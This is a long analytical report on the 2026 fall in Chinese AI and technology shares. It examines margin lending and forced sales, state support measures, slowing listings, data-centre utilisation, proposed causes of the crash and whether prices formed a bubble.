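Brokers divide the value of a borrower's account by the debt. One branch manager told 第一财经 that his staff warn clients when this ratio falls to 150%, warn them again at 140% and ask for more collateral at 130%. If a client does not provide it in time, the broker can sell the shares. Some firms wait until the ratio falls to 120% before selling.

In the example below, an investor puts in 1 million yuan and borrows another million, the most the rules allowed until 30 November. The investor has no spare cash, and the broker sells just enough to bring the ratio back to 150%.

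| Thousand yuan | Shares | Loan | Investor's own money | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200% |
| Price 30% below purchase | 1,400 | 1,000 | 400 | 140% |
| Price 35% below purchase | 1,300 | 1,000 | 300 | 130% |
| Broker sells 400 | 900 | 600 | 300 | 150% |
| Price 44% below purchase | 780 | 600 | 180 | 130% |
| Broker sells 240 | 540 | 360 | 180 | 150% |

The first forced sale comes after the share price falls 35%, and the second after it falls only another 13%. By then the shares are down 44% and the investor has lost 82% of the original million.

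These sales can set off others. Suppose one borrower bought at 100 yuan a share and another at 96, both with the largest possible loan. They reach the 130% line at 65 and 62.40 yuan. If the first borrower's broker sells at 65 and the sale pushes the price down to 62, the second borrower's broker has to act too, although nothing about the company has changed. When thousands of borrowers have bought at slightly different prices, each round of sales can trigger another, and this can continue for days.

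### Did brokers sell borrowers' shares on a large scale?

Rumours of mass forced selling spread on 17 July, after margin debt had fallen by 172 billion yuan in 11 trading days, but they were very probably false. At one branch surveyed by 凤凰网, about 400 clients owed money. Only 14 of them had collateral worth less than 140% of their debt, and the broker had sold the shares of one. Four other brokerages or branches in the survey had no forced sales that day. An executive at a large broker told 第一财经 that more borrowers had reached the 130% line than at any other time in 2026, but only about a third as many as at the height of the 2015 crash. Most of them added cash or other collateral.

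There are good reasons to believe the brokers' reassurances, even though brokers have an interest in calming their clients. Few clients borrow the maximum, and the branch manager guessed that no more than 3% of those with loans had done so and put everything into technology shares. Exchange rules also cut the collateral value of some shares to zero every Friday, namely those that trade above 300 times earnings or belong to loss-making companies, so nobody could borrow much against the most inflated shares.

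Early buyers also had a large cushion. Someone who bought the STAR 50 with a full loan at the end of March had 3.5 million yuan of shares against 1 million of debt by the end of June. The index would have had to fall 63% from its high before the shares were worth only 130% of the debt.

The July surveys are too early to show what happened in November. By then the STAR 50 had fallen 47% and ChiNext 50%. A 35% fall is enough to bring a June buyer who borrowed the maximum to the margin-call line. On 20 November, the margin balance fell by 42.5 billion yuan, its sixth daily fall in a row, according to 金融界's *周末4000亿大招剑指“两融”* (2026). Cambricon, Innolight and SMIC were among the shares that borrowers sold most.

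Even so, forced sales were probably a small part of the total. Three per cent of the peak margin balance is about 90 billion yuan, or a tenth of what borrowers repaid by 25 November. This estimate is rough, because it relies on one manager's guess and the riskiest borrowers may have had larger loans than average. But brokerage insiders quoted by Yicai Global in late October also saw no risk of widespread forced selling. Most borrowers seem to have sold by choice, to protect what they had left. Their sales pushed prices down too, so margin debt still made the fall worse.

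Forced selling was more serious elsewhere in Asia. Hedgeweek reported that wealthy investors in Hong Kong and Taiwan faced demands for more collateral in early November. In South Korea, brokers had forcibly sold shares in as many as 460,000 accounts by mid-July, according to a headline on Wallstreetcn.

Mainland investors have started borrowing again. Margin loans in Shanghai and Shenzhen rose by 86 billion yuan between 25 November and 3 December, to 2.2 trillion, according to 上海证券报's *两市融资余额增加51.74亿元* (2026). Since 30 November, an investor with 1 million yuan of collateral can borrow 1.25 million instead of 1 million, according to Global Times' *China cuts margin requirements for A shares* (2026). This allows more buying, but a new borrower who uses the whole allowance reaches the 130% line after a 28% fall instead of 35%.

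## Government action, new listings and data-centre projects

The easier borrowing rule of 30 November reversed a restriction imposed in January, when the authorities thought shares were rising too fast. Both changes served the government's aim of a "slow bull" market, in which savers stay invested and technology companies can keep selling them new shares.

### Holding the market back

On 14 January the exchanges announced that investors would need collateral worth at least 100% of what they borrowed to buy shares, up from 80%. 财联社's *三大交易所同时宣布，时隔十个月融资保证金重回80%，积极信号明确* (2026) credits the rule with slowing the growth of margin debt. But the rule applied only to new loans and did not discourage people from putting borrowed money into AI. Margin debt still grew by 18% from the start of the year to its June peak, mostly through loans for buying electronics and communications shares.

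Regulators also restricted high-frequency trading, in which computers place large numbers of orders within fractions of a second. The restrictions can reduce sudden price swings during the day, but they do little for savers who buy overpriced shares and keep them.

The state-backed investors that sold during the rally are nicknamed the "national team". Reuters, writing in The Straits Times, did not say which shares they sold or how much.

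Beijing came close to what it wanted in the broad market, where the CSI 300 rose 7.6% in the first half of 2026. The STAR 50 rose 64% over the same period, so its effort to restrain prices clearly failed where they were rising fastest. If state investors mainly sold broad index funds, that would help explain the difference, because such sales put little pressure on any one chipmaker.

The policy did raise money for companies. Wu Qing, chairman of the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), said on 19 October that listed companies had returned 2.1 trillion yuan to shareholders in 2026 through dividends and buybacks. According to China Securities Journal, that was 2.7 times what companies had raised by selling shares, which implies they raised about 780 billion yuan. Shareholders as a group received more cash than they paid in, though the companies paying large dividends are probably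 older and in less exciting businesses than those raising money.

### Support measures from July to November

| Date (2026) | Measure | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | CSRC meets investors and promises stability | CSI 300 has its worst month since January 2016 |
| 19 October | CSRC approves 18 funds of a new type | CSI 300 enters a bear market three days later |
| 2 November | More central bank money for share purchases and buybacks | Market falls to new lows in late November |
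| 22 November | Exchanges announce the lower margin requirement | CSI 300 closes at 3,898 three days later |
| 27 November | State Council asks the national team to do more | STAR 50 rises more than 15% that day |

The July meeting produced few concrete steps. According to Xinhua's *China vows to keep capital market stable* (2026), Wu Qing promised more honest company accounts and better protection for investors. Investors at the meeting asked for higher dividends and closer regulation of computer-driven trading. ChinaTechNews' *China's AI IPOs Fail To Lift A Slumping Stock Market* (2026) reported at the end of July that Beijing's efforts had not stopped the losses.

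Wu Qing met market participants again in early October, and in his speech on the 19th he put stability first. The funds approved that day were active exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose units trade on an exchange like shares. Most ETFs copy an index, but the managers of these funds choose the shares. The funds had raised more than 35 billion yuan by 2 November, and 16 of the 18 had reached their limit of 2 billion yuan each.

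The CSRC described the November measures in a published interview with one of its officials. Two of them expanded central bank programmes that began in 2024:

- Under the swap facility, brokers and fund companies give the central bank securities as collateral and receive government bonds or similar paper, which they can easily turn into cash to buy shares. The first two rounds came to 105 billion yuan in two years. The third was for more than 100 billion.
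- The central bank also lends to commercial banks so that they can finance share buybacks and purchases by large shareholders. It cut its rate for these loans to 1% and made the programme permanent. Applicants had so far asked for up to 440 billion yuan.

The CSRC also planned to make buybacks easier. Companies would no longer have to wait six months after listing before buying back shares to support their price. Under the old rule, Unitree would have to wait until February. A share price below the offering price would also become a valid reason for a buyback, but that would be of little use to the best-known AI companies. Even after their falls, Moore Threads, CXMT and Unitree were trading at more than twice their offering prices.

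Announced buybacks also tend to exceed actual purchases. In the first ten months of the year, companies in Shanghai and Shenzhen announced plans worth 237.7 billion yuan and bought back 134.5 billion, although some of the plans had not yet ended.

The new margin rule may have a similarly modest effect. Unlike January's rule, it lets brokers recalculate existing loans, according to 第一财经's *沪深北交易所降低融资保证金比例下限至80%* (2026). Market analysts estimated it would allow nearly 400 billion yuan of additional borrowing, about 300 billion of it from existing accounts. Between late November and 3 December, margin loans rose by less than a quarter of the estimated total, and some of that rise came before the rule took effect.

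Regulators had some reason to think that more borrowing was safe. 上海证券报's *融资保证金比例降至80%今起施行 新老合约同步适用* (2026) reported that the average borrower's account was worth 241% of the debt on 26 November. An account at that average would have to lose 46% of its value to reach the 130% margin-call line. But the average doesn't show the weakest accounts, which are the ones that matter in a crash.

### The State Council meeting of 27 November

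Premier Li Qiang chaired the meeting. The official summary, carried by 金融界, called for a stronger national team, higher dividends, more buybacks and more share purchases by insurers and pension funds. It also called for improving the role of Central Huijin, a state investment company that already acts much like a stabilisation fund, so that the company could supply "ample liquidity". The summary gave no amount or share-price target.

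Liu (2026), in *China's State Council meeting calls for greater role by 'national team'*, quotes the economist Yang Delong on the unusual timing of the meeting summary. The government normally publishes these summaries after trading ends, but it released this one just before the afternoon session. ChiNext and the STAR 50 were each up about 4% at midday. ChiNext closed up 11.61% and the STAR 50 more than 15%, so about two thirds of the rise came after the announcement.

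Official figures published the same day may explain part of the rest. They showed profits in high-tech manufacturing up 50.9% in the first ten months. Some investors may also have expected government support, because this was the second State Council meeting in a month to discuss the stock market.

| Index | 26 November | 27 November | 4 December | Change since 26 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
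| Shanghai Composite | 3,477 | 3,606 | 3,619 | +4% |
| CSI 300 | 3,900 | 4,063 | 4,060 (3 December) | +4% |
| Shenzhen Component | 10,084 | 10,814 | 10,701 | +6% |
| ChiNext | 2,190 | 2,444 | 2,354 | +7% |
| STAR 50 | 1,170 | About 1,350 | 1,361 | +16% |

Several of these levels are calculated from percentage changes. A week later, most of the gains remained, despite the heavy selling of 4 December.

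The promise of liquidity probably explains why this announcement moved prices when earlier ones had not. If a support fund has a fixed amount of money, traders can keep selling until it runs out. In *China to Give Greater Role to State-Backed Funds to Steady Capital Market* (2026), Tao Chuan, chief economist at Guolian Minsheng Securities, told Yicai Global that the central bank could lend to Huijin and two other state investors if necessary. A fund with that backing can't run out of yuan. Tao added that the support was meant to stop disorderly selling and that ordinary price falls would continue.

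There is a cost to this, because a public promise from the premier gives savers more reason to expect a rescue next time.

### What was bought, and by whom

The national team does not publish its purchases as it makes them. The available figures cover everyone who bought through a given route between early October and late November.

| Route | Net purchases (billion yuan) |
|---|---|
| All equity ETFs | Nearly 800 |
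| – funds tracking blue-chip indexes such as the CSI 300 | 400 |
| – ChiNext funds | Over 100 |
| – STAR 50 funds | Over 100 |
| Insurers, pension funds and other long-term investors | About 280 |
| Company buybacks and purchases by large shareholders | Nearly 60 |

The ETF figures come from Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the meeting, and the long-term investors' total comes from Yicai Global. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) gives the last figure. The rows overlap because an insurer can buy an ETF, so they should not be added together.

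ETFs let a government support the market without choosing which companies to help. When a large buyer asks for new units, the fund has to buy the shares in its index. The inflow equalled more than a quarter of the 2.9 trillion yuan that equity ETFs held by late November.

The national team very probably bought much of the blue-chip total. Xinhua describes several days when trading in those funds suddenly surged and the main indexes then stopped falling, which looks like buying by one or a few very large investors. The evidence is weaker for the ChiNext and STAR 50 funds, whose investors bought more as prices fell, because small investors hoping for a rebound often do that too.

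So at least half of the ETF money went into funds that hold many banks, insurers and consumer companies. The roughly 100 billion yuan in STAR 50 funds was only about 2% of what the index's companies were worth in late October. The CSI 300 fell 3% between 22 October and 25 November, and the STAR 50 fell about 12% between late October and 26 November. State buying may account for the difference, but expensive shares usually fall further than cheap ones anyway.

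### New share offerings since July

Several of the biggest AI share sales went ahead while the market was falling. In July and August, CXMT, Unitree, Z.AI and Alibaba together raised about 170 billion yuan, and Innolight listed in Hong Kong. The second steep fall began afterwards, in September.

In late October, Hong Hao, chief investment officer at Lotus Asset Management in Hong Kong, told Reuters that the slump would now stop many companies from listing. The mainland figures in Yicai Global's *China’s IPO Market Cools in Second Half Amid Tighter Scrutiny* (2026) seem to support this, although the slowdown had begun well before Hong spoke.

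| Mainland listing applications | January–June 2026 | July to early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the exchanges | 242 | 6 |
| Reviewed | 103 | 40 |
| Approved at review | 99 | 39 |
| Ended before listing | 32 | 43 |

Much of the drop from 242 to 6 is seasonal. The accounts in a Chinese listing application normally remain valid for six months, so companies rush to apply with their annual accounts by the end of June, and the next rush comes in December. A fair comparison would be with July to November of an earlier year.

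The number of listing applications that ended early is better evidence. It rose from about five a month to about ten, and many of the companies involved make semiconductors. Tian Lihui, a finance professor at Nankai University, attributed the increase mainly to companies' results no longer meeting the listing requirements. He also mentioned excess inventory in the chip industry, disrupted supply chains and difficulty agreeing on valuations. Of these causes, only the difficulty over valuations follows directly from lower share prices.

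The authorities probably slowed listings on purpose. Industry insiders told Yicai Global that regulators adjust the pace to match how much new stock the market can absorb. The CSRC openly did this during an earlier slump, in August 2023. Issuing fewer new shares supports the price of existing ones by reducing competition for investors' money, but it also reduces the funding that the slow bull market was supposed to provide.

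Of the companies that reached a review, 39 out of 40 passed. In his speech promising stability, Wu Qing also promised to make it easier for technology companies to list and to sell more shares later. The queue shrank, as Hong had predicted, but the market stayed open to new listings.

In Hong Kong, companies have been calling off share sales at the last minute. Hemei Pharmaceutical was due to list on 9 November and hoped to raise up to HK$1.04 billion. It postponed the sale because of market conditions and returned applicants' money, according to 钛媒体's *港股IPO大撤单*. Four mainland fund companies had already committed to buy shares.

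Hemei is a drug developer, and no AI or chip company appears to have publicly blamed the share slump for postponing or shrinking an offering. Some of the chip companies that abandoned mainland listings may well have done so because of the slump, but Yicai Global does not name them or say how much they had hoped to raise.

### Are China's data centres empty?

The claim that Chinese data centres stand idle dates from 2025. Zuhair's *Has the AI Data Center "Bubble" Popped in China?* repeated an MIT Technology Review report that more than 80% of the country's AI computing resources were unused. Speculators who had bought Nvidia chips were selling them cheaply because too few customers wanted them.

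The research firm SemiAnalysis tracks more than 1,000 Chinese data centres building by building. Its September report, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), puts their total capacity at over 24 gigawatts, second only to the United States. The report describes high vacancy and fierce price competition among landlords, but also a shortage of space suitable for AI. The industry developed by renting small spaces to many customers, while an AI developer wants whole buildings with a great deal of power.

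Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai computing company, described the same problem at a conference in November, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). Zheng said that training a model takes a large linked cluster, which a collection of small ones cannot replace. Chips that are fully booked in the afternoon may sit idle at night, and the places with cheap electricity are often far from customers. At the same event, Xie Rendong of Tencent's cloud business said demand was growing three times as fast as supply. Xie sells computing power and has an interest in saying so, but he also reported a 62% rise in computing rentals in the first quarter, which would be hard to explain if customers were scarce.

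No national figure for the share of AI chips in use is very reliable, because published estimates of China's total capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to SemiAnalysis, and people define "used" differently. If an operator buys 100 chips, installs 90 and rents out 72, and customers keep those busy half the time, it can truthfully report that 90%, 72% or 36% of its chips are in use.

New data centres are also partly empty at first. GDS, one of China's biggest data-centre landlords, takes about 12 months to fill a hall, according to *GDS Q3 2026* (Sean, 2026). If a landlord doubles its space evenly over a year and each new hall fills steadily over 12 months, a quarter of its total space will be vacant at the end of the year, even with everything on schedule. This may explain part of the 330 megawatts that GDS's competitor VNET has not yet put to use.

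Ferrario (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing in *Chine. Des centres de données vides* that much of the capacity is still unused and that investment continues because Chinese banks lend according to political priorities, as they did for solar panels and electric cars. This fits the older, badly located centres well but the large AI sites less well, because companies such as ByteDance, TikTok's owner, are renting them. GDS and VNET signed orders for 1.3 gigawatts in the first half of 2026.

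### Did the share slump stop any projects?

No developer is known to have cancelled, delayed or shrunk a named data-centre project because of the fall in AI shares. Construction seems to have sped up. SemiAnalysis counted about 20 gigawatts of projects with a completion date and another 30 that companies or governments had announced, together twice the existing capacity. *China accelerates data center expansion as the West faces mounting opposition* (Wu, 2026) described faster building in November, when share prices were near their lowest. That month, CNA's *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres* (2026) reported from Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, where data centres are replacing potato fields and residents worry about water.

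The most likely reason is that most of the money doesn't come from the stock market. ByteDance, which uses about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity, is not publicly listed. State telecom companies own a third of that capacity. Alibaba and Tencent can pay from their cash flow, savings and loans.

Alibaba and GDS came closest to a retreat. Alibaba said it might lower its 2032 target, but it had plenty of cash, so the new American limits on chips are a more plausible reason than its share price. In 2026, GDS will build about 12 billion yuan of data centres but pay its suppliers only 8.5 billion, leaving the other 3.5 billion for later. That could be a sign of strain, but builders often receive part of their money after the work is done, and the unpaid amount grows when a company builds more.

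It may also be too early to see an effect. Chinese developers typically take up to a year to build a large data centre, so those opening now secured their funding before the slump. Projects still mostly at the planning stage are more exposed to the slump. In July, as AI shares were plunging, officials in Dongguan announced a 100 billion yuan computing park on a barren island. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reported that they plan to finish it by 2030, so they have years to shrink it without formally cancelling anything.

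## Explanations for the fall and whether it was a bubble

Reuters found "no obvious selling trigger" for the fall in late October, The Straits Times reported. Traders blamed high prices, tax bills and possible foreign bans on Chinese data-centre equipment. Other accounts add weak returns on AI spending, new share offerings, rising interest rates, expensive oil and a worldwide sell-off in technology shares. All of these were real, but a cause can explain the fall only if it came at the right time and hurt the shares that fell most.

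| Proposed cause | When it was strongest (2026) | Shares it should hurt most |
|---|---|---|
| Very high share prices | April–June | Chip, robot and AI model companies |
| Back taxes on companies | May–July | Companies with doubtful tax breaks |
| Tax on offshore trusts | Late July–October | Founder-run companies in Hong Kong |
| Threatened US equipment ban | August onwards | Optical-parts makers |
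| US limits on renting chips abroad | From 19 November | Internet groups, model developers |
| Weak returns on AI spending | June onwards | Big spenders and their suppliers |
| New share offerings | July–August | Other technology shares |
| Rising interest rates | June, September–October | Companies with distant profits, especially in Hong Kong |
| Expensive oil | October, early December | Companies in countries that import most of their oil |
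| Worldwide technology sell-off | October–November | AI shares everywhere |

The fall came in two stages, in July and from September to November, and mainland growth shares fell the most. The Hang Seng Tech Index was down nearly 39% for the year on 25 November, according to Faisal. It had lost 19% by the end of June, so it fell about 25% after that, half as much as the STAR 50 and ChiNext did. Technology indexes in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea were still up for the year.

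### Back taxes on companies

The traders' "tax bills" could mean either of two campaigns, one aimed at companies and the other at rich individuals.

证券时报 found that at least 108 mainland-listed companies had announced back taxes in 2026 as of 2 July, for a total of 9.64 billion yuan. Both numbers were already higher than for all of 2025. Most cases came from disagreements over tax breaks. A new system finds such cases automatically by comparing tax, bank and customs records. *China's tax crackdown* (Zhang, 2026) reported concern that the campaign could expand because local governments were short of money.

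Most of the companies had little to do with AI, although the timing fits well, since 34 of them made their announcements in June and the press took notice just as AI shares began to fall. Drug and healthcare companies accounted for 20 cases and 1.75 billion yuan. The largest bill, 1.41 billion yuan, went to the farming company Beidahuang, whose shares fell 22% in three days. Electronics companies were also on the list, but the bills for all industries totalled less than 0.5% of what the STAR 50's members lost in July.

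Investors may have worried more about future taxes. Recognised high-tech companies pay 15% tax on profits instead of 25%, and officials were finding companies that had claimed this rate wrongly. A company that loses the lower rate keeps 75 yuan of every 100 yuan of profit instead of 85, or 12% less. If every company in the STAR 50 had lost the lower rate and investors had paid the same multiple of after-tax profit, the index would have fallen by 12%, much less than its actual fall of 47%.

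There was no general tax increase either. 陈 (2026) reported in *上半年A股上市公司缴税费2.5万亿元，税负平稳* that mainland-listed companies paid 6.7% of their revenue in taxes and fees in the first half, slightly less than a year before, while their profits rose 19.5%. The tax authorities supplied these figures and have a reason to sound reassuring, but they took them from the companies' published accounts.

### The tax on offshore trusts

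Many rich Chinese families keep shares in offshore trusts, where a trustee abroad holds assets for them. On 24 July the finance ministry and the tax administration issued rules for taxing these trusts, which the law firm Stephenson Harwood explains in *CHINA’S NEW OFFSHORE TRUST TAX RULES*. The tax is 20% of the gain on assets when they enter a trust, and 20% of the trust's income every year after that. China Money Network's *China Cracks Down on Offshore Trusts to Capture Overseas Wealth* (2026) adds that people had until 22 October to pay any tax they owed on trust income from before 2026 and on assets put into trusts since January 2023. Taipei Times (2026) put the offshore wealth at stake at up to $1.2 trillion.

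Some owners had to sell shares to pay their tax bills. AsiaOne's *China's super-rich scramble to exit offshore trusts, raise cash as taxman knocks* (2026) describes a technology billionaire's family office that was selling about half its share portfolio. A lawyer told the reporters that clients couldn't deduct losses on shares from their tax bills, so when prices fall, owners have to sell more shares to pay the same bill. To pay HK$100 million, an owner has to sell 1 million shares at HK$100 each, but 1.67 million at HK$60.

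Share prices can fall when a founder sells a large stake. Caixin Global (2026) reported that a trust linked to the founding family of the restaurant chain Haidilao sold 4.65% of the company in September, and that the shares fell 9.1% that day. Investors then worried about similar sales at other founder-run companies in Hong Kong, including the phone maker Xiaomi, but China Money Network's *China’s Tax Changes Spark Concerns of Founder Share Sales* (2026) found no sign that more sales were imminent.

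The trust rules could not have started the fall, because they came three weeks after it began. Local tax offices had also been demanding details of trust income since at least the spring, as Caixin Global (2026) reported on 1 April, and AI shares soared despite those demands.

The tax could better explain the second stage, which was under way as the October deadline approached. But founders' trusts mostly hold shares listed in Hong Kong or New York, and the selling was heaviest on the mainland. In the days after the October holiday, Shenzhen's growth shares fell sharply while Hong Kong's broader market held up better, according to China Economic Review. The STAR 50 fell another 12% after the deadline, although some owners were still paying then. Yicai Global's *China Begins Pursuing Unpaid Offshore Trust Taxes Under New Rules* reported orders to 25 people in Beijing and Qingdao. The tax probably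 hurt some Hong Kong shares, but it can't explain much of the fall in Shanghai and Shenzhen.

### Interest rates and oil

Higher interest rates reduce what a future profit is worth today, and the reduction is larger for profits further away. If investors want a return of 8% a year, 100 yuan of profit ten years from now is worth 46 yuan today. At 9% it is worth 42 yuan, or 9% less. The same change reduces the value of a profit expected next year by only 1%. Most of the value of an expensive AI share lies in distant profits, so higher rates reduce its value more than that of a bank share.

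China Economic Review cited rising bond yields as one reason ChiNext fell 4.5% and the STAR 50 fell 4.1% on 28 September. In late October, the yield on ten-year US government bonds was close to 5%, according to *China's Stock Market Has Lost $2.4 Trillion*.

Rates can't have been the main cause. A full percentage point is a large rise for a few months, yet it reduces the value of the profit in the example by only 9%, and that of a profit 20 years away by 17%. Hong Kong's currency peg ties it to American rates, so its shares should also have fallen more than the mainland's, but after June they fell much less. And on 30 October, technology shares fell while investors were buying US bonds for safety, which pushes yields down.

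The war with Iran made oil expensive. Brent crude reached $112.80 a barrel on 22 October, according to The Korea Times' *Worldwide drops for AI stocks send Wall Street toward its worst day* (2026). Expensive oil raises companies' costs and adds to inflation, which can keep interest rates high. But oil had last been that expensive in May, according to AsiaOne's *Sharp drops for AI stocks overwhelm markets worldwide as oil prices jump* (2026), and the STAR 50 was then in the middle of its 75% rise. South Korea and Taiwan import nearly all their oil, while China produces some of its own, so their shares should have done worse than China's.

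### The October sell-off

American AI shares began to fall sharply in mid-October. The Nasdaq lost more than 4% in the week to 16 October, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street tumbles as worries about AI trade and high oil prices* (2026), and another 2.6% on 22 October. Investors were worried about the cost of financing data centres. They had also begun to react strongly to small disappointments. Lam Research, which makes chipmaking equipment, beat forecasts for its latest quarter, but its shares fell 11.6% because its outlook was slightly weaker than expected.

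Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank said that "the wobbles of recent weeks all collided at once" (Edwards, *It's another horrible day in the markets*, 2026). OpenAI had reportedly been forced to accept a lower valuation than it wanted in its latest fundraising. A week later, Intel's shares fell 28.6% in a day and MSCI's index of world shares fell 1.5% (AsiaOne, *Stocks fall on AI cash burn worries while bonds rally with oil*, 2026).

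The sell-off very likely made China's losses worse, but it came late. On 28 September, before the Nasdaq reached its record, ChiNext closed at 3,139.82, already 28% below its June high and more than halfway through its eventual fall. The STAR 50 had lost a quarter of its value in July alone.

### US restrictions, AI spending and the Chinese economy

The timing is also wrong for most of the American measures. The first press report of a possible ban on Chinese transceivers appeared in August, and the rule on renting chips abroad took effect on 19 November, so neither can explain the July fall. The US communications regulator did propose stricter rules on Chinese components on 1 July, the day the fall began, but Shanghai had closed before offices in Washington opened. Restrictions on Nvidia's chips also don't explain well why Moore Threads and MetaX each lost more than half their value, since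 keeping out a competitor should help them. The threat of a ban is a good explanation only for part of the fall in the shares of optical-parts makers.

Weak returns on AI spending fit more of the evidence. Davidsen (2026), in the Danish newspaper article *Kinas AI-boble er bristet*, gives this as the main cause and points out that AI has yet to earn back its huge investments in the West either. Doubts about returns were already hurting shares in Hong Kong in June, and Tencent's third-quarter results later gave investors good reason for them. The doubts also extend to chipmakers, because customers who can't make money from AI will eventually buy fewer chips. But American investors had the same doubts and kept buying until October.

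International Business Times' *Shanghai Stocks Slide Toward Yearly Lows as China Tech Sell-Off Deepens* (2026) also cites fading hopes of government stimulus, weak earnings and trade tensions. These are plausible reasons for the CSI 300's slow decline from August. They explain July's fall less well, because a weak economy should hurt banks and shops more than chipmakers, and the large Shanghai companies, many of them banks, lost only 2.2% that month.

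### Why China fell further

High share prices best explain the difference between China and other markets, because the same bad news lowers the price of an expensive share more. If investors expect one company's profit to grow by 42% a year for six years and another's by 15%, and then cut both growth rates by a quarter, the profit they expect in the sixth year falls by about 37% for the first company and 18% for the second.

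| | Fast-growing company | Slower company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected growth before | 42% a year | 15% a year |
| Expected growth after | 31.5% a year | 11.25% a year |
| Profit in year six, before (today = 1) | 8.2 | 2.3 |
| Profit in year six, after (today = 1) | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| Fall in that profit | 37% | 18% |

If investors value both companies by their profit in year six, the first company's share price falls twice as far as the second's. The STAR 50 was also far more expensive than the Nasdaq 100 relative to past profits, so a worldwide loss of confidence could easily hit China hardest. The pattern within China fits this explanation too, since chip, robot and model companies fell furthest, while Alibaba, which was never very expensive, had mostly fallen before July.

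The shares were already expensive in March, so high prices can't explain why the fall began in July. The fall may not have needed a trigger. A price that depends on new buyers stops rising when they run out, and borrowing to buy shares had peaked just before the STAR 50 did. CXMT's huge offering then competed for investors' money in July. Once prices were falling, investors who had bought only because prices were rising had a reason to sell.

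### Was it a bubble?

People loosely call any large rise and fall in prices a bubble. Under a stricter definition, a bubble occurs when no reasonable forecast of profits supports the prices. A crash doesn't prove there was a bubble, since unexpected events can make a reasonable forecast wrong. Better evidence would be prices that only implausibly large profits could justify, prices that collapse even though profits match forecasts, or buyers who admit they are counting on selling to someone else.

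At its peak, the STAR 50 was worth about $1.2 trillion, or 250 times its companies' yearly profits of about $4.8 billion. To give buyers an ordinary return of 10% a year for a decade and end at 30 times earnings, the companies would have to earn about $104 billion a year by 2036, nearly 22 times as much. That target was not absurd for 50 companies, since CXMT, which was not yet in the index, was earning at a yearly rate of about $33 billion in the third quarter. But CXMT's profit came from a memory shortage. The companies' profits grew after June, yet their shares fell. Chinese investors called buying shares to pass on to someone else "beating the drum and passing the flower", after a children's game.

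According to Faisal, Jian Shi Cortesi, a fund manager at GAM Investments, said in November that Chinese AI shares would have to fall by a further 30 to 50% to be attractive. A fall of that size from the STAR 50's level on 26 November would leave the index 63 to 74% below its June high. The index has since rebounded, so it would have to fall 40 to 57% from its level on 4 December to get there. The estimate is weaker evidence of a bubble than it sounds, because a price that a fund manager finds attractive is lower than a fair one.

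The usual argument against calling it a bubble is that profits were rising. Rising profits show that the companies are real businesses, but whether it was a bubble depends on how prices compare with those profits. If profits grew by 50% a year, a share at 100 times earnings, the STAR 50's level in October, would be at about 30 times after three years if its price did not change. A share at 250 times, the level in June, would take more than five years to reach the same point. Both prices therefore depended on years of fast growth from companies that compete with one another.

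William Bratton, a strategist at BNP Paribas Securities, has said that the market offers buying opportunities for careful investors, The Straits Times reported. He was talking about prices after most of the fall, so his view is compatible with shares having been far too expensive in June. The word "careful" suggests that he thought only some were good value in October.

US policy is a more serious objection. An investor in June could reasonably have expected Innolight to keep selling to American data centres, and a later US ban on its products would not make that forecast unreasonable, only wrong. Innolight's shares traded at about 35 times its annualised profit just before the first report of a ban, so their price never depended on the kind of growth that the chip designers' prices did. This argument doesn't apply to Moore Threads, which has little to lose from a ban on optical parts.

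The definition also has a weakness, because analysts can produce a forecast to justify almost any price. JPMorgan's October target for Unitree, which depends on robots improving very quickly, was not far below the shares' first trading price. Someone who finds that forecast reasonable can deny that even Unitree's shares were in a bubble.

Shares in chip, robot and AI model companies were very probably in a bubble at their highs. The term fits the optical-parts makers less well, and it hardly fits Alibaba.

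### Did the losses spread to other countries?

Schwartz raised the question in The Week of whether China's slump would affect AI markets elsewhere. There are several ways it could:

- Funds that own shares in several countries may sell their Korean or American shares to repay clients who are leaving because of losses in China.
- Banks outside the mainland may lose money on loans secured by Chinese shares. A private banker at an international bank told the reporters of the offshore-trust story that banks were lending clients money for their tax bills, with shares in the clients' own companies as security.
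- Foreign suppliers lose orders if Chinese companies cut their spending on AI.
- Investors elsewhere may see the crash as a warning and sell AI shares at home. Reuters called it an "ill omen" for world markets.

There was little sign of any of these by early December. The Nasdaq rose to a record in early October, when the STAR 50 had been falling for three months, so the warning had had no lasting effect on American investors by then. Market reports attributed the fall in American shares later that month to Lam's outlook, Intel's results, the cost of data centres and oil. Chinese losses may have added to the nervousness, but the fall seems explicable without them. Data-centre construction in China was speeding up, so suppliers weren't losing orders to a slowdown there, and no large bank loss on Chinese shares appears to have come to light.

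Other Asian markets also recovered without China. Asian shares as a whole rose in November because of a technology rally at the end of the month, according to *Asiens Börsen uneinheitlich nach KI-Rally* (2026). *Asien-Schluss* (2026) reported that AI shares lifted Tokyo, Taipei and Seoul on 1 December, while investors in Hong Kong sold Chinese technology shares. *Leitbörsen in Asien schließen uneinheitlich* (2026), in the Austrian magazine trend, attributed part of Seoul's gain to record South Korean chip exports. Chinese markets fell that day after a survey showed the slowest factory growth in three months.

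On 4 December bad news spread in the other direction, from America to Asia. Deutsche Bank's strategists blamed the day's technology losses on the report about OpenAI's revenue, according to trend's *Leitbörsen in Asien schließen mit Abgaben* (2026). RYT9's *Asia Markets* (2026) reported that Tokyo's Nikkei index fell more than 3% at one point, and Chinese shares also fell.

Cheap Chinese models could still hurt American developers by forcing them to lower their prices. This competition is a risk to the same foreign shares, but it would exist even if Chinese share prices had never fallen.
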